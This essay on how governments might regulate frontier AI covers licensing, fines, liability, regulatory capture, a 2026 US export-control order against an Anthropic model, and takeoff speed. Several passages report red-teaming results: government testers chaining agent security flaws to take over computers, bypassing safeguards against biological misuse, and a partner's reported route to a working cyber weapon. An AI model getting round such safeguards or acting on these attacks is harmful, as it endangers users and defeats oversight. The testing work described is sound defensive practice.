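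Incident reporting has a weak point, because the company usually knows first and decides whether the event counts. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The attack came days before the AI Office could punish anyone for failing to report. The Office has since opened confidential reporting channels for employees and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Amodei proposes that companies disclose serious incidents publicly. Outsiders could then notice what an agency overlooks, but a public report may have to omit the details of a flaw that others could exploit.

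### Approval

*Licensing* means an activity is forbidden until an authority approves it. Neither the European rules nor Amodei's principles require licensing. A developer in Europe must notify the Commission about an advanced model and follow the rules, but it can sell the model without permission. Amodei's principles require tests and let the government intervene.

Licensing and a power to block lead to different results when officials can't tell whether a model is safe. Licensing keeps such a model off the market, so most errors are delays to useful models. With only a power to block, the model is released, and the errors include releasing dangerous models. Because tests so rarely prove a model safe, these cases will be common, and the choice between the two rules may matter more than the quality of the tests. Hibbard put the burden of proof on the designer, while the AI Act and Amodei's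 principles largely put it on the state.

Amodei's proposed waiting period partly avoids the problem, because an agency can enforce it without judging whether a model is safe. For 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model appears, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal that a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The agency would need to read internal logs to learn when training finished and what researchers were doing with the model.

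A company could avoid the "significantly greater capabilities" threshold by making small improvements. Twelve updates, each 5% better than the last on the agency's scale, would add up to an 80% improvement without one significant jump. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, in its model the wait delays full automation of AI research by only about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Researchers could also claim that they were using the new model for safety work, and many findings are useful for both safety and capabilities.

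### The power to stop

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could settle a misunderstanding or use up valuable time.

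These powers apply to the European market, so a company could obey an order by leaving Europe and go on training the same model in California. A recall is also nearly useless once a developer has published a model's weights, since copies will be on computers all over the world.

Amodei would let the US government block training and internal use as well as release, if they pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials could then act while a dangerous model is easiest to contain, but they would have to interrupt an expensive project based on early and ambiguous evidence. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent them from acting on secret or arbitrary grounds, as Anthropic might say the Commerce Department did in June. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because risk assessment is poor. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting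 companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The threshold for government action is just as important. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly given lawmakers a draft bill in October that allowed action only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Requiring imminence makes sense for a model that is about to go on sale with a known flaw, but it works badly for training, because the best time to stop a dangerous project may be months before it can hurt anyone. A test of "unacceptable" risk is broader, which gives officials more room to act early but also to abuse the power.

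The AI Futures Project would rather have the agency enforce a cap on computing power for capabilities research, like the 15% cap Larsen and Dean proposed. Officials could enforce it without deciding whether any particular model was safe, though they would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research.

### Penalties

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out when the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model. It must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, gave wrong or incomplete information, refused access to a model or ignored a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, it must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

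The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is much more than the $1 million per violation that California's law allows. But a developer that expects to lose its lead if it waits a month might release the model and pay the fine.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. In the invented race between two developers, any fine above 0.24 makes care the better choice if the agency catches every hasty developer. If it catches only one in three, the fine has to exceed 0.72, almost three-quarters of what winning is worth. Amodei's company proposed in June that penalties should depend on global revenue and rise with each repeated violation, which would stop a company from treating fines as a regular expense. Fines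 can do little to deter a developer that believes its dangerous model is safe.

### Courts and private regulators

Some people would give much of this work to the courts. *Liability* makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful even where no official has written a rule. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a draft federal bill by former White House adviser Dean Ball, would leave judges free to apply common law, consumer protection and other general laws to AI as they do to any technology. Courts also have an advantage over regulators because they judge a particular accident after the facts are known and don't have to predict what a new model will do.

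That advantage disappears if the harm is too large to repair. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer has assets of $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It therefore has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the accident. If the accident kills everyone, there will be no lawsuit. Law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. This would make developers pay in advance for the risks they run, but only if small accidents come first and a jury can estimate how close they came to something worse.

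Amodei wants both liability and regulation. He writes, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. A company that can be sued even when it obeys regulations has a reason to act on a danger that its regulator has missed.

The government could also license private organisations to regulate developers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, developed this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and every developer must hire a licensed regulator that can achieve them. Licensed regulators can pay higher salaries than a ministry and compete to invent better tests. In June, Amodei listed this as one of two ways to organise testing. The other was an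 agency like the Federal Aviation Administration.

Competition among regulators can go wrong if developers choose the most lenient one. The government could assign regulators to companies, or it could repeat a sample of the regulators' tests and withdraw the licence of any regulator that had passed a dangerous model. Either remedy would require officials who know enough about AI to tell a rigorous regulator from a lenient one.

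## Can governments regulate well enough and fast enough?

An AI regulator could have every power on Amodei's list and still fail. The companies might win over its officials, or the officials might not understand the models. A president could use its powers against his enemies. Developers in other countries could ignore it, and AI might advance too fast for any law. Most of the evidence on these worries is recent, and some of it dates from June 2026.

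### Whose interests the regulator serves

*Regulatory capture*, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate, can happen without bribery. Suppose a loophole saves five AI companies $1 billion a year and costs the 340 million people of the United States the same amount together. Each company gains $200 million, which can pay for a lot of lobbying, while each person loses about $3 and will probably never hear of the loophole. Officials also need help to understand a new technology, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies that supply this expertise have their own interests at stake.

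Regulatory capture can make rules too strict as well as too weak. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies use regulation to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote David Sacks making a modern version of this argument, that compliance has fixed costs. He is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $40 million a year.

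The usual reply is to exempt start-ups. A company that only just passed the $500 million revenue test in Anthropic's June proposal would pay 4%. The "small custom models" that Sacks worries about are mostly adaptations of someone else's model. Under European guidelines, a business that adapts a model counts as its developer only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. So neither design would impose heavy costs on the businesses Sacks describes. But exemptions leave gaps, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

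People who study AI lobbying mostly fear the opposite kind of capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet found a profitable product to protect, which is no longer a good reason. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and that argument has become stronger since the interviews.

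Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Even so, most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public, which is hard to establish when people disagree about what the public needs. Their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation.

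*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. This shows how popular the claim is, but if the claim is true, a company that makes it isn't engaging in capture.

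In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined a more formal kind of influence, the written comments that US agencies usually have to invite before they make a rule. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

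Tran and colleagues conclude only that companies probably do not capture AI policy through public comments alone. Private meetings with officials, such as dinners, leave no such record. Their finding is a reason to make rules in the open, where universities and campaigners can submit their own evidence and check what companies tell officials.

People whose work AI threatens might capture a regulator, just as AI companies might. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies could press a central agency to hold AI back. This is a good argument against giving one agency power over all uses of AI, but a much weaker one against an agency that deals only with catastrophic risks, since a law firm gains little from stricter tests of whether AI can help make biological weapons.

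### What officials are able to judge

Hibbard thought officials could judge AI designs because the designers would have to convince them. He added on 26 May 2003 that if some smart designers refused to cooperate, others "just as smart" would. But today's developers can't fully explain their own models. An inspector who insisted on a complete explanation would have to refuse every licence, and the companies and their customers would press the government to replace the inspector.

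Officials approve some things that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete theory of how they make people unconscious, and drug regulators judge them by how patients respond in trials. Government AI testers similarly study a model's behaviour by trying to make it do something dangerous.

Britain set up the first national body for this work, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress allotted up to $10 million to set up the American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly 3,000 staff.

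Small teams have still found faults that developers missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them, an attacker could take over the computers the agent was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. By the end of that year, the British institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time the institute's experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

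Neither institute can require developers to provide access to a model or forbid its release. Developers give access voluntarily, and have not always done so. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had yet to give the British institute the early access that the government had announced. Relations have since improved. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

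In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government more help: earlier access to its most advanced models, engineers to work beside the government's testers, and a "significant" amount of computing power. This should improve the tests, but it will also make the testers more dependent on the company they are testing, which is one way regulatory capture begins. Congress could avoid this dependence by paying for the computing power itself.

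Even well-equipped testers have to decide what to test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that a model that looks unremarkable by itself may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and a real network. Testers can't try every combination, and customers will invent new ones after release.

The government's experts also need some say in its decisions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* objects that the agencies with most of the government's technical expertise in this field were only given consulting roles, while the White House chief of staff helps decide which models the order covers. The Federal Aviation Administration had plenty of engineers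 when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but its managers sometimes overruled them.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Governments want power too, and Hibbard expected them to build AI for political and military ends. He conceded Yudkowsky's point that governments deserve no more trust than individuals. In June 2026, the US government took two of the world's most capable models off the market without any AI law.

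The order of 2 June asked developers to share frontier models with the government voluntarily, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to help them defend their software. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

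*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the very different reasons the two sides gave for the order. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to repair the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

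Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to find some software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one. It tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that CAISI tested Fable's safeguards as they stood before and after the order and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

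The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules let the Commerce Department tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one to control who could use an AI model.

The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers Fable's customers, who see the model's answers but never its weights or code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but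 he applied the order to foreigners from all countries. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. So the order produced a safety improvement within 18 days, but a very small one if Anthropic was right about the flaw.

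On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a general release on 8 July. In August the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for reviewing models but did not publish it. In the *Lawfare* article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and who has seen the rules.

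Critics across the political spectrum agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a regime of involuntary preapproval. The libertarian Cato Institute said it was troubling for the rule of law that so few facts were known. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

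In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner gives two examples of how an administration could abuse secret rules. It could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

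Officials may have had a real security concern as well as a grudge. Conner, a sharp critic of the administration, concedes that its action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published standards or evidence, outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

This episode supports Yudkowsky's distrust of officials, but not leaving AI to self-regulation. Although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, the government could still withdraw a product overnight from hundreds of millions of people. Without such a law, government power over AI has no agreed limits. Anthropic, whose model the government had just withdrawn, still wants a law that lets officials block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Amodei had asked in June for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

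A statute could also make abuse easier by giving a future president clear authority to do what Lutnick did on doubtful authority. Conner therefore wants a time limit on any power to restrict models. He would also require the government to disclose any use of that power, and he would let companies challenge its use in court and possibly let Congress overrule it.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

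Rules may burden the careful companies that obey them while others hide or move abroad. Hibbard answered in 2003 that a secret project would move more slowly because it would have to hide its computers, designers and network use. That answer still holds for the largest models, which need enormous data centres. Moving abroad is difficult too, since a developer would have to find new data centres, staff and a supply of chips that the United States may refuse to export. It would also remain subject to the laws of any country where it sold its models.

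Controlling finished models is much harder. If Kimi could find the same software flaws as Fable, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used Kimi. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026) concludes that a restriction like the one on Fable is hard to sustain while similar models remain available. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. Officials can trace a chip by its serial number, but they can't trace a model's answers that way. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. These are good reasons to regulate chips and training instead of relying on controls over who may use a model.

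Most worries about foreign rivals concern China. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that the American restrictions of June could hand Chinese developers a victory. Companies make the same argument whenever regulation threatens them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said they regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulating AI so that the United States can win an "arms race" with China. The argument may still be right, but how much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. If American developers are six months ahead, a two-month wait still leaves them four months ahead.

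China regulates its own AI developers, though people who make this argument tend to assume it doesn't. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials have approved hundreds of services. The rules mainly protect the Communist Party from unwelcome political content, and they don't limit how capable a model may become. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, became leading developers under these rules, so requiring approval before release doesn't have to ruin a country's AI industry.

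China and the United States are in much the same position as the two developers in the invented race. Both would suffer from a catastrophe, and each fears being the only careful one. So far they have agreed on little beyond general principles. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not require the signatories to act. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

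Andy Burnham's proposed global pact rests on the principle that humans must stay in control of AI. Hardly any government would openly reject that principle, so the difficult part will be checking that governments follow it. Bill Joy's model for giving up dangerous technologies included the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The nuclear arms agreements of the same decade worked better, largely because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

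Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a new AI model or answering customers. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the buildings, and neither China nor the United States has yet agreed to that.

Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and hoped time would solve it, since the non-democracies were "gradually disappearing". They have not disappeared, and Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, recorded a worldwide decline in freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. An agreement on advanced AI will have to include at least one powerful government that voters can't remove.

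### Laws that arrive too late, or not early enough

Ben Goertzel attributed the 2003 quarrel to different expectations about takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, he thought, "government regulation, careful peer review and so forth are potentially relevant". A fast takeoff would offer few such safeguards. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard was more hopeful, partly because he expected whistleblowers to give voters plenty of warning.

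The EU AI Act shows how long a large law can take. The European Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, included no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such duties to a bill they were already negotiating. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

AI has changed much faster than the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models which could barely program four years earlier now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. People still decide what to build, so the models do not yet do most of the research, but their programming makes each later step faster. Amodei expects that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a nation of geniuses in the time Congress may need to pass a law.

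Li Gan's model, in which the race lasts only 18 months, gives a rough idea of the mismatch. Eighteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, ChatGPT did not yet exist. A common safety rule stretches the race in the model to 69 months, slightly longer than the roughly 63 months the EU needed to propose, pass and begin enforcing its rules. But the companies slow to that pace only if the common rule already binds them, so lawmakers would have to act before they gained the extra time.

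Some people conclude from this that law is too slow to matter, while others conclude that governments must have their powers before the dangerous period begins. Both are partly right, because passing a law takes much longer than using one. The European rules took more than five years. Lutnick's order reached Anthropic three days after Fable's release and took effect within hours.

Suppose AI takes a year to go from worrying to uncontrollable. A legislature that starts writing a law at the start of that year will probably finish too late, but an agency that already has inspectors and the power to halt training could act within weeks. If the change takes only a few days, even that agency will be too slow, unless it had already limited the available computing power or refused to license the project. Goertzel's point therefore needs correcting, because regulation can matter in a fast takeoff,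 but only if it is in force before the takeoff starts. Hibbard's advice to wait until machines showed real intelligence is dangerous if superintelligence follows soon after.

There is also a good argument against legislating early. Amodei cites the "Collingridge dilemma", the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act contained detailed rules that did miss the worst risks.

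Legislators can partly escape the dilemma by settling early the rules that are unlikely to change, such as who may inspect a developer, what it must report and who can order it to stop. An agency can then revise the technical standards as it learns. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, wants mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate and clear emergency powers "in place before the next major incident". Some of the technical groundwork has begun. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the executive order of 2 June rejected licensing but called for a government benchmark to detect when a model has become dangerous. Any licensing system would need such a benchmark.

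If a power is broad enough to meet unforeseen dangers, a president can also misuse it. Congress could make emergency orders expire after 30 days, but that would not have shortened the order against Anthropic, which lasted only 18. Requiring the government to give its reasons in writing on the first day and defend them before a judge within the week would have helped more.
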